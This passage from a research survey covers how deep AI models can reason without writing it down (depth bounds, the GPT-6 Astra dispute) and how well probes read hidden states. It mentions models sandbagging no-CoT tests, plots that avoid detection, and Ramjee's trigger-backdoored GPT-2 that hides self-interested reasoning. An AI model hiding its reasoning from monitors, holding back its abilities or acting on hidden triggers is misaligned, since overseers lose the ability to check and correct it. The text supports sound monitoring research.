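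Nobody can find the shallowest possible circuit for a real network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the depth of the circuit the network already implements, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The main rule is that adding n numbers takes log₂ n levels, rounded up, because the gates can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on.

The paper's smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four neurons each and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, which takes two levels. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the products in two rounds and applies its activation function, which takes four levels. The output repeats the multiplication and the two rounds of addition, which takes three levels. The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

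They applied the same rules to Gemma 3, a family of language models whose weights Google has published. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, and each of these layers adds 169 levels. The other four cover the whole text of T tokens and add 151 + 2 log₂ T levels each. Including the steps before the first layer and after the last, the total is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T levels. At the maximum of 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15, so the bound is 4,490 levels.

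| Model | Layers | Bound for T tokens | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 levels of depth.

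Counting by hand takes hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes a bound from a model's code in seconds. It misses some shortcuts, and its bounds are about 28% higher than their hand counts. They ran it on a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters. In this design, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so only about 11 billion parameters are active for any one token. The program calculated a depth of 4,096 for this model, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they infer that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones.

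That comparison unfairly favors the mixture-of-experts model, which had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and a text of 128,000 tokens. The difference in layers matters a good deal, but the difference in length hardly does, since it accounts for only 128 levels by the formula in the table. Per layer, the figures are about 146 for the mixture-of-experts model and 235 for Gemma, and Gemma's extra normalization steps may explain some of the remaining gap. The result still shows that a developer can add many experts without making the model deeper, because experts sit side by side.

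### How the bound grows in other designs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how fast the bound grows for designs that don't put every step into words. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the length of a hidden state, T the number of tokens and K the number of continuous thoughts. The table omits constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows like |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L (log T + log D) |
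| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer with continuous thoughts | K L (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory nobody can read | no limit in these terms |

"Recurrent network" here means a network that passes a state from each token to the next, not a recurrent-depth model. An unwritten path through such a network can run along the text as well as up the layers. With continuous thoughts, the path can also return to the first layer once per thought. If a model stores vectors between conversations and later builds on them, the path can grow with every use.

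The third row assumes that nobody can interpret the thoughts. If SIM-CoT's decoder reliably turned each thought into the step it holds, every thought could be a marked point and the bound would shrink to that of a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge whether a point should be marked. An overseer can test whether the point's contents alone are enough to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The overseer can also look at how the step was trained. A step trained mainly to imitate human writing, or to look good to human readers, will probably be readable, while one trained only to be useful for later steps may not be.

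### Redwood's version, NLS depth

Both tests are open to dispute, and the first requires a finished model. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research wanted a figure that a developer could calculate before training begins. Their measure, "natural-language-rooted node-separated" (NLS) depth, differs from the earlier one mainly in what may interrupt an unwritten path.

Under this rule, a step interrupts the path only if pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as prose, code, images or sound. The developer must also not have since widened the range of possible outputs or changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data. Coconut does not meet these conditions because its outputs have become vectors. Models that learn a private vocabulary of new tokens, or that blend several candidate tokens into a single input, don't meet them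 either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a verbalizer can make a hidden state interpretable, and so lower the depth, if it reads the state well enough, but Sheffield and colleagues count the state as opaque however well it can be read. They doubt that such readings can fully replace written reasoning, and expect them to work less well as models grow.

A drawback of fixing the answer in advance is that the NLS depth doesn't change if reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, gradually turns its chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they consider legibility much harder to define and measure than a path through a circuit.

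They also allow more powerful gates. Each can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may contain up to 10²⁶ of them. One gate can then do what took several before, and some calculations run alongside others. For Gemma 3 1B they count 73 levels in each of the 22 short-range layers, 79 in each of the four long-range ones, and 32 at the output:

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the depth of the same network at 4,490. A depth figure therefore means little without the counting rules behind it. It also isn't a number of thoughts, because most of the levels add up long lists of products. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers who keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, counted in the same way.

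### A count for a 40-layer model

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of a hidden state, and S is the length of the text (S stood for parameters in the earlier definition). The brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, which is close to the detailed count.

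Take an imaginary model with 40 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and room for 131,072 tokens. The two logarithms are 12 and 17, so each layer costs 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 levels:

40 × 82 = 3,280

Now let the middle 20 layers run four times before each word. The model passes through 10 layers, then 80, then 10 again, which makes 100:

100 × 82 = 8,200

The loop has made the model 2.5 times as deep without adding a single weight.

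If the original 40-layer model used continuous thoughts instead, each thought would require another full pass. Sheffield and colleagues multiply the depth of one pass by the number of thoughts, so six thoughts come to 19,680 levels and a thousand to 3.28 million. Existing experiments are far below that. GPT-2 has 12 layers and short hidden states, and by the same formula one pass is about 800 levels deep. Six thoughts on GPT-2 come to about 4,800 levels, well under the looped model above. Sheffield and colleagues are concerned about the same idea in a large model that reasons for thousands of steps.

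Two looped transformers could both run their layers four times and have entirely different bounds on depth. In the ordinary version, the unwritten path ends with each word. Geiping and colleagues also described a variant in which different loops share their stored attention data, so an early loop at one word can use what a late loop produced at the word before. The unwritten path then continues from word to word, and Sheffield and colleagues note that depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

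### The trend in published models

Among models with public weights, NLS depth closely follows the number of layers, and Sheffield and colleagues found that it has grown slowly. None of the models that reason in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. The researchers would be surprised if any company's secret model had more than twice that.

Depth has risen roughly as the fourth root of a model's active parameters. Developers who follow the usual advice on balancing model size against training data increase active parameters as the square root of training compute, so depth should rise as the eighth root. Training compute for leading models has been growing about fivefold a year. If both patterns continue,

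5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22

so depth grows by about 22% a year and doubles every three to four years. The imaginary loop above would bring about four and a half years of that growth at once.

Two models stand out from the trend for different reasons, which an overseer would not see by comparing only their totals. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a repetitive normalization procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, adding about 100 levels each time, or 12,200 in total. But the procedure handles only 16 numbers at a time and uses no learned weights, so it can't hold any reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues call its effect on the count a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3 is deep because some of its attention layers carry a running state along the text. Sheffield and colleagues consider that depth a real, if moderate, concern.

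### What a depth bound doesn't limit

A model's depth limits how many dependent steps it can perform in sequence, but barely limits how much work it can do in parallel. A person adding 1,024 numbers performs 1,023 additions one after another, while a circuit that adds them in pairs needs only ten levels. A model wide enough to solve a thousand versions of John's problem at once would need no more depth than it needs for one. A task that takes a person a long time can therefore need little depth in a model.

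Some tasks seem to need long chains of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve certain problems that ordinary computers solve in reasonable time. One such problem is planning a series of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. Sheffield and colleagues expect that an elaborate plot by an AI system would also need a long chain. A model may weigh many strategies in parallel, but at some point it has to choose one and keep revising it. This is an argument from analogy, since nobody has shown how long a chain any particular plot would need.

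To cover parallel work, Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation that a system does without passing through readable text. A group of AI agents that exchange hidden states could do far more of this computation than one agent, even if the longest path is about the same length.

Acting on bad intent may take very few reasoning steps. When John's problem comes with the hint "I think it's 60", copying the 60 takes fewer steps than calculating it, so a limit on steps strict enough to rule out the copying would also rule out the arithmetic. Korbak and colleagues consider it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think many do, especially those involving planning ahead and avoiding detection, but a model already trusted with an important task might do damage with a single bad decision.

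### What models can do without writing

A depth bound limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. To find out how much a model does in practice, researchers measure its no-CoT capability, which is what it can do when it must answer without writing any reasoning. They often express the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes at a fixed success rate.

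Such tests come closer to what an overseer cares about, but their results depend heavily on how researchers run them. Sheffield and colleagues raise this problem about *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 14-model study by Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026). A model in that study may have failed only because it didn't try hard without its scratchpad. Researchers can train a model to answer directly, but the training may teach it new skills, so the test would overstate what it could do before. With too little training, a model that holds back its abilities will look weaker than it is. Researchers also can't run the test until the model exists.

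OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines no-CoT capability, which is how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and controllability, which is how much it can control what it writes in one. OpenAI found that some architecture changes improve no-CoT capability, as does lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pre-training). Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

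Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The link probably exists because good prediction sometimes requires working something out. If a text states John's problem and is followed directly by "The answer is", the model can predict the next word well only if it can work out the answer, 60, without writing anything.

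Pre-training aims to lower perplexity, so unwritten reasoning can grow even if a model's design and depth stay the same. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between base models' perplexity and the finished models' capability without chain-of-thought, and asks the leading laboratories to publish this relationship for their own systems. Much of the detail here comes from Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of that post. According to Barlark, draganover estimates that an internal OpenAI model can do tasks that take a person 25 minutes (uncertainty range 15 to 50 minutes) with no visible reasoning, and that this will rise to one-hour tasks in 2027 if the trend holds.

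Outsiders have trouble checking such estimates because they can't always switch off a commercial model's reasoning. Barlark reports that the post excluded any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of the questions, and marked an answer wrong whenever one of the remaining models reasoned. The second rule would tend to understate what those models can do.

### GPT-6 Astra

How much reasoning a model can leave unwritten became a public dispute in September 2026. On 1 September, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that the report relied on an anonymous source who knew about Astra's development and identified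 the technique as recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and one of Sheffield's co-authors, said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered the next day that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", the model OpenAI released in 2023. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence, and that OpenAI referred to this statement when asked for more. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-authored the paper by Korbak and colleagues. In that paper, Korbak and colleagues ask developers who adopt a design without a monitorable chain of thought to document the decision when they deploy the model.

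If Pachocki's figure is right, it rules out the most worrying designs. A model that took a thousand continuous thoughts would exceed the limit hundreds of times over. But a model could still repeat some of its layers a few times. Suppose GPT-4 had 40 layers, like the imaginary model. A 40-layer Astra could then run its middle 20 layers three times and be exactly twice as deep as GPT-4, but a fourth run would exceed the limit. A model with fewer layers could repeat them more times and stay within the same limit.

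GPT-4 is also a generous baseline, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth and it wasn't Astra's immediate predecessor. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. At the rate published models have been getting deeper, depth would normally take three to four years to double. Pachocki's short statement also doesn't specify where the count begins and ends. If it covers a single forward pass, it would miss any unwritten path that continues from one word to the next.

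Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models, and people disagree about whether the architecture is the cause. In his full statement, which IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026) carries in Chinese translation, Pachocki described chain-of-thought monitoring as fragile and getting worse. He said the reasons were unrelated to changes in architecture and that he would explain them later. The November study, which lists him among its senior authors, partly supports him, since perplexity, reinforcement learning and model-written data can all change without a change in architecture. But it also names some architectural changes as a cause of better unwritten reasoning.

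According to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation with a summary of Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), Raschka sees no evidence that looping caused the decline. He argues that a more capable model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret. This is a good explanation of why Astra writes less, but a weaker one of why monitors do worse, because a short chain of thought can still contain everything a monitor needs. And if a model writes less because it does more of the work in its hidden states, the overseer can read less of its reasoning, whether or not a loop is responsible.

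Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. The most specific evidence for that view comes from a post by draganover. Barlark reports that draganover fitted the relationship between perplexity and no-CoT capability to models older than Astra, then checked where Astra fell. Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark, and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about 8 above it on another. OpenAI had included Astra in its own fit, which made the model appear to be on trend.

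Gaps that large would be hard to explain by chance, and they suggest that something besides better prediction has improved these models' unwritten reasoning. Looping is an obvious candidate, but OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time, and a line fitted to older models may not hold for newer ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in its pre-release tests, which is consistent with either a general trend or a change in one company's design. To separate the causes, somebody would have to train two versions of the same model, with and without the loop, to the same perplexity and compare what each can do without writing out its reasoning. Only OpenAI has what it needs to run that comparison for Astra.

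## Probes as state estimators

An overseer can use a limit on depth to work out how long an unwritten chain of reasoning could be, but finding out what it is about requires reading the hidden states. The usual tool for this is a probe. In control theory, a state estimator uses measurements to estimate a system's internal state or some property of it. A probe fits that description, though it lacks most of the parts that make engineers' estimators reliable.

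### Building a probe

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since put probes of this kind into its public Gemini products. The researchers start with prompts whose labels they know, 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless request. They run each prompt through the model and store the hidden state at every token, from one layer near the middle. Then they adjust the probe's weights to make this loss as small as possible over all the examples:

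loss = −ℓ log s − (1 − ℓ) log(1 − s)

Here ℓ is the label and s is the probe's score. An attack that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.3. This fitting changes only the probe, not the language model.

A prompt has as many hidden states as it has tokens, so the probe also needs a way to combine them. The simplest is to average, but if one token in 1,000 scores 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01 and the attack disappears. An attention-pooled probe learns which positions to count:

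score = σ(Σⱼ aⱼ (v · hⱼ)), where aⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

The vector v measures the property at position j, and the vector q sets how much that position counts. Kramár and colleagues found that attention pooling raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Probes that used the highest-scoring position did better.

Researchers then choose which layer to probe and, in a continuous-thought model, which step. A 12-layer model with six thoughts has 72 places to read. Researchers can fit a probe at each place and keep the best, but one of the 72 may look good by luck, so they need to test it on fresh examples. Alternatively, one probe can learn to combine the layers, as in the hint experiments by Ferreira and colleagues. Finally, researchers choose a threshold. Kramár and colleagues set theirs on a separate set of examples and gave false alarms the most weight. Their best probes cost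 less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that judges the same prompts, because Gemini computes the hidden states anyway.

What a probe estimates depends on the labels used to train it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares probes trained on the same kind of hidden states with three different labels: whether the final answer was correct, how often the model reaches the correct answer when it restarts from a given point, and the step at which an attempt stopped being recoverable. A probe trained on final-answer correctness can indicate that an answer is probably wrong, but it isn't trained to find where the reasoning failed.

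A high score can also come from the probe instead of the model, because a probe's accuracy reflects both what the model encodes and what the probe learned from its labels (Jin and Rinard, 2024, *Latent Causal Probing*). On some tasks, probes trained on random labels have been about as accurate as probes trained on the real ones.

### Luenberger observers and Kalman filters

An engineer who can't measure a whole system usually builds an observer, which is a simulation of the system that runs alongside it. At each step, the observer predicts the next state and corrects the prediction with the latest measurement. David Luenberger described the standard form in the 1960s. In the notation of the earlier linear example, with A for the dynamics and C for the sensor, it is

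x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + L (y(t) − C x̂(t))

Here x̂ is the estimate. The bracket holds the gap between the actual measurement and the one the observer expected, and the gain L sets how strongly that gap moves the estimate. If e is the true state minus the estimate, subtracting the two equations gives

e(t+1) = (A − L C) e(t)

In a simple example, the system is a single number that shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step, the sensor reads it directly, and the gain is 0.5. The true value starts at 20 and the observer's estimate starts at 10, an error of 10. After one step, the estimate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 14 and the true value is 18, so the error is 4. Each further step multiplies the error by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, reducing it to 1.6 and then 0.64. Without the sensor correction, the error after three steps would be 7.29.

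A gain of 0.9 would remove the error in a single step, but it would also pass 90% of any measurement error into the next estimate, compared with 50% at the lower gain. If a linear system is observable, the engineer can choose gains that make the error shrink as fast as desired, but faster correction makes the estimate more sensitive to noise.

A Kalman filter calculates the gain, so the engineer doesn't have to choose it. As *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026) sets out, the filter needs a description of the noise, both the random disturbances in how the state changes and the errors in the measurements. Along with its estimate, the filter keeps an error covariance, which describes how far off the estimate is likely to be in each direction. When the prediction is uncertain and the sensor is good, the filter moves a long way towards the measurement. For example, if the prediction has an error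 variance of 4 and the measurement has one of 1, the filter goes 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the way to the measurement, and its new estimate has an error variance of 0.8. If the noise description is right and the system is linear with Gaussian noise, no other estimator has a smaller average squared error.

*Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) builds a Kalman filter into a language model and explains that the filter's noise terms stand for uncertainty and for whatever the model leaves out. They don't have to represent real randomness.

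### What is left to estimate with full access

In the scalar example, the sensor reads the state directly, so the observer would be unnecessary if the readings were exact. An overseer with a full log of hidden states has exact readings and likewise doesn't need an observer to estimate the state. *On the Relation of State Space Models and Hidden Markov Models* (2026) makes the same point about Mamba and similar language models, whose hidden states are determined exactly by the input.

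An observer for the hidden states would make more sense for someone who has the model's design but sees only its text. *From Gradients to Riccati Geometry* (2026) sets up a similar filter that treats each emitted token as a noisy measurement of the hidden state, although its purpose is to correct the model's own states during generation.

With a full log, only a labelled property of the state is left to estimate, which is the setting of functional observability.

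| | Observer or Kalman filter | Ordinary probe on a full log |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to estimate | A state that the sensors show only in part | A labelled property of a known state |
| Source of the readout | Equations for the system and its sensors | Labelled examples |
| Model of the dynamics | Yes | No |
| Correction of an earlier estimate | At every step | None |
| Error covariance | Yes, in a Kalman filter | None |

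A probe's score of 0.8 is only the output of the fitted formula, though it may look like a probability with a margin of error. Measuring how often such scores are wrong takes new labelled examples.

Researchers could supply some of what probes lack as state estimators. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) shows that in ordinary transformers, a linear approximation predicts well how a small change in one layer's hidden state affects the next layer. Looped models are harder to predict over long stretches. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted linear maps from earlier hidden states to later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The maps worked over about two loops on Huginn but failed between one loop and the next on Ouro. Given a riddle about the currency of "the country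 shaped like a boot", Ouro represented Italy in both its second and third loops, but the linear map between those loops did not preserve that representation.

Such maps predict the hidden state, which an overseer with full access already has. The overseer lacks a rule for how the property changes from step to step. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), researchers steered a language model with a hidden variable that had eight possible values and changed according to a rule they had set. Since they also knew how each value affected word choice, they could calculate the exact probability of every value after every token. Nobody has such a rule for reliance on a hint or an intention to deceive.

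### Tracking a property across steps

One design that Kramár and colleagues tested comes close to an observer. It scores each token with an ordinary linear probe and keeps a running estimate m:

mⱼ = mⱼ₋₁ + 0.5 (scoreⱼ − mⱼ₋₁)

This is Luenberger's formula with A = 1, C = 1 and a gain of 0.5. It assumes that the property stays constant, and each new score moves the estimate halfway toward that score. The same formula could be applied to scores from successive continuous thoughts or loops. Whether it would help depends on how the property changes across them and whether successive scores have different errors.

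In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the probe flagged 170, and 80 of those flags (47%) were correct. Suppose a probe at the next step has the same error rates. If its mistakes are independent of the first probe's, it also flags 64 of those 80 answers and 9 of the 90 false alarms, so 88% of the answers flagged twice relied on a hint. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, the share stays at 47%. The model computes each latent state from the ones before, so successive states are far from independent, and the share will usually lie between these two figures.

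The best evidence that tracking can help comes from written reasoning. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) ran a probe at every token while seven reasoning models wrote out their thoughts. In the main experiments, the probe predicted whether the final response would be harmful, as labelled by an automated classifier called WildGuard. Single-token scores changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. On one test set, a probe that used only the last token averaged an AUROC of 72.0%, while one that kept the strongest signal so far in each dimension reached 92.5%.

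Chrabąszcz and colleagues then trained a second classifier on the shape of the whole series, including its average, slope, peaks and swings. Where the single-score probe had an AUROC below 70%, the second classifier added 21.7 points on average. Part of this gain came from cases where the single-score probe did worse than chance. On one dataset, its AUROC for a Gemma model was 30.7%, so reversing its scores would have given 69.3%. The second classifier reached 80.2% without training on that dataset.

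The advantage was much less clear when the chain of thought looked harmless but the response was harmful, which is when an overseer most needs help. At a 5% false positive rate, both methods caught roughly 40% of these cases, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### When a loop settles

A probe can read the same positions in a looped transformer after each loop. Averaging repeated sensor readings of a steady quantity reduces error because the noise varies between readings. Logged hidden states have no sensor noise, so if the state stops changing, the probe gives the same score with the same error each time, and averaging doesn't help.

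A one-number loop shows the problem:

sᵢ = 0.5 sᵢ₋₁ + 5

If the state starts at 0, it goes to 5, 7.5 and 8.75. If it starts at 20, it goes to 15, 12.5 and 11.25. After ten loops, both runs are within 0.01 of 10, the fixed point, which the loop leaves unchanged. Later readings add almost no information about where the state began.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in four looped models, using 256 math problems. They measured how far each layer's hidden state was from its value after 128 loops. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to loops all settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. Unlike Ouro, the three that settled receive the original question again on every loop. In tests on untrained networks, removing this repeated input made every design unstable.

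Each layer inside the block settles to its own fixed point, so the state goes through the same cycle on every loop. An overseer tracking changes over time therefore has to compare outputs from the same layer, because the first layer's output will differ from the fourth's even when the model has stopped making progress.

Blayney and colleagues also trained linear probes on the hidden states to pick the right answer to multiple-choice science questions, using the dataset's answer key as labels. On Huginn, the probes became much more accurate over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off, so tracking this property would mostly show change in those early loops.

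Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that measurements taken after a loop has reached its fixed point place no constraint on the computation that led there. They also trained 64 small looped models to perfect accuracy on two simple tasks. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%, but a common test that skips one loop could not distinguish the accurate models from the inaccurate ones. In all 50 models that had solved enough longer problems to test, skipping a loop never made a correct answer wrong.

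They recommend measuring when each answer settles, which they define as the first loop after which the decoded answer at a position no longer changes. On tasks that combine a list of operations in order, this measurement showed that the models worked through the list at a steady pace. Models trained with as many loops as list items solved one item per loop. An overseer who can store only part of a looped model's run should therefore keep the early loops and only one or two of the late ones. For Ouro, whose answers don't settle, the overseer needs a reading from every loop.

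### Bad reasoning behind good answers

*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) is the most direct test of probes on harmful latent reasoning. Ramjee built MoralChain, a set of 12,000 short social scenarios, and had GPT-4o write a moral and a self-interested line of reasoning for each. In one scenario, Jack has never repaid a friend who lent him $10,000. The moral reasoning ends with Jack repaying the loan and adding something extra, and the self-interested reasoning ends with him saying he gave the money to charity.

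Ramjee then trained GPT-2 as a Coconut-style model with two triggers, which are special tokens at the start of the prompt. The training examples with only the first trigger paired self-interested reasoning with a moral action, and those with both triggers paired self-interested reasoning with an immoral action. The second trigger alone had no effect.

On 1,000 test scenarios, the model chose the moral action 94.2% of the time without triggers, 91.7% with only the first, 93.8% with only the second, and 12.4% with both. Someone who read only the actions would hardly notice the first trigger.

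The property that the probes estimated was whether the model was in the state that the first trigger produces, and the labels came from the prompts: positive if the first trigger was present and negative if it was absent. Ramjee trained one linear probe for each of six thoughts, on runs with both triggers against runs with only the second. The test was to separate runs with only the first trigger from runs with none, where the actions look alike. The probe on the first thought was right 89.4% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.951. Accuracy fell at every later thought, to 58.3% at the sixth. (A second count in the same paper gives 74.0% for the sixth thought, but it also falls at every step.)

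Averaging all six thoughts before applying a probe gave only 68.7%, much worse than the first thought alone, because the average gives a faded signal as much weight as a fresh one. An estimator that modeled how the signal fades would put most of the weight on the first thoughts.

Ramjee interprets the decline as planning followed by suppression, with the model first considering the immoral action and then moving towards the moral one. A simpler explanation is that the probe detects the first trigger. In both training and testing, every positive example has that trigger in its prompt and no negative example does. The model also has to keep track of it to behave differently when both triggers are present, but a record of the trigger isn't in itself bad reasoning. Adding the second trigger alone left the thoughts almost unchanged, which is some evidence that the probe picks up more than an extra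 token. But the second trigger has no effect by itself, so the model didn't need to keep track of it.

The existing data would allow a better test. Ramjee defines a run as being in the bad state if adding the second trigger would lead to an immoral action. In about one scenario in eight, adding it did not lead to one, yet those runs are still labelled positive. A probe that responds to the reasoning should score those runs lower than the other runs with the first trigger, whereas one that responds to the trigger should score them about the same.

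### Readings that change with the layer and the decoder

Lu and colleagues read Huginn's hidden states with two fixed decoders instead of a trained probe. The logit lens applies the model's final word-scoring step directly to a hidden state. The coda lens first passes the state through Huginn's two closing layers. With each decoder, they measured how highly a particular token ranked in the vocabulary. That token, which served as the label, was either the model's own final prediction or a known result of the sums.

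In the first test, Huginn ran 16 loops on each of 100 problems such as (9 + 8) \* 2. With the logit lens, many of the top tokens from the first three layers of the loop were numbers, but almost none from the fourth were, and the fourth layer's tokens included words such as "friendships" and "impulse". With the coda lens, nearly all the top tokens from the fourth layer were numbers, and almost none from the first two were. The hidden states were the same, and Lu and colleagues had changed only the lens, which in control terms is the sensor. An overseer who used only one lens would have drawn the wrong conclusion about at least one layer.

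To look for intermediate results, they therefore used only the layer that each lens read best. They chose 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly and whose results were all single digits. For 2 \* 3 + 1, they tracked the ranks of the intermediate result, 6, and the final answer, 7. Both rose quickly in the first loops, with the final answer ahead, but in most problems the intermediate result moved ahead at around the sixth loop. This is weak evidence either way, because Huginn answers only 19% of such problems correctly and so may have no reliable method to find, and because a fixed lens can miss a value that a trained probe would detect.

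Intermediate results are easier to find in CODI, but only in short problems. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) used chains of calculations with known intermediate values as labels. With two or three steps, the intermediate values were readable in CODI's thoughts. With four or more, only the last one before the answer remained readable. An overseer looking for an early value in a long problem would probably find nothing, and could not tell whether the model had skipped the value or held it in a form that the probe missed.

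### Following a probe through training

Developers may also want to know when a capability first appears inside a model, ideally before it affects behaviour. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, studied this in a recurrent-depth model with 30 million parameters. The model answered questions about an artificial world, and each question required following a chain of relations from one entity to another. The property to be estimated was the final answer, one of 40 possibilities. The labels were exact because the program that generated the world also computed every answer.

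Lam-Muir applied linear probes just before the answer position, and only to questions the model didn't yet answer correctly. When the questions were in English-like sentences, the probes identified the right answer 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for both random guessing and an untrained copy of the model, and 4.8% for a baseline based on how common each answer was. With questions in abstract symbols, the probes reached 10.2%, against 4.6% for both the untrained copy and the frequency baseline. Some information about the answer was therefore present before the model could give it, but far too little to rely on in a single case.

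Lam-Muir concluded that the data could not show how the probes' accuracy changed over training. A question leaves the test pool as soon as the model answers it correctly, and the questions that leave are probably the ones with the strongest signal. A drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the information was fading or that those questions had left. Lam-Muir looked for a set of questions that stayed in the pool and covered all 40 answers, but found none for any of the 136 pairs of checkpoints, even neighbouring ones.

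The same problem exists within a single run. If an overseer tracks a probe only until a model commits to an answer, the late readings come only from runs that took a long time, which may differ from the others in many ways.

### Probes that read confidence

A probe can also succeed by detecting something the overseer could have found more easily. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested this on standard transformers with probes for how badly the model predicted each token of ordinary text. The labels needed no human judgment because the text contains the actual next token, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

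Models tend to make larger errors when they are less confident, and their confidence is visible in the token probabilities. A probe that had learned only to detect low confidence would therefore look good at predicting errors. To remove this effect, Carmichael ranked the probe's scores and the losses, subtracted the part of each that the model's confidence and the size of its hidden state could explain, and correlated what was left:

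ρ = corr(score − explained part, loss − explained part)

On GPT-2, the correction reduced the correlation between probe score and loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Also correcting for how evenly the model spread its probabilities over the vocabulary reduced it to 0.211. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and the size of the hidden state removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, with a range of 43.8% to 75.8%.

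An overseer at the middle level of access may already have the token probabilities, so only what a probe adds beyond them is a reason to ask for hidden states. The 60.3% figure applies to prediction errors in ordinary text and may not hold for reliance on a hint or for harmful plans. But the check takes little work, and anyone who reports a probe's accuracy on a latent reasoner could include it.

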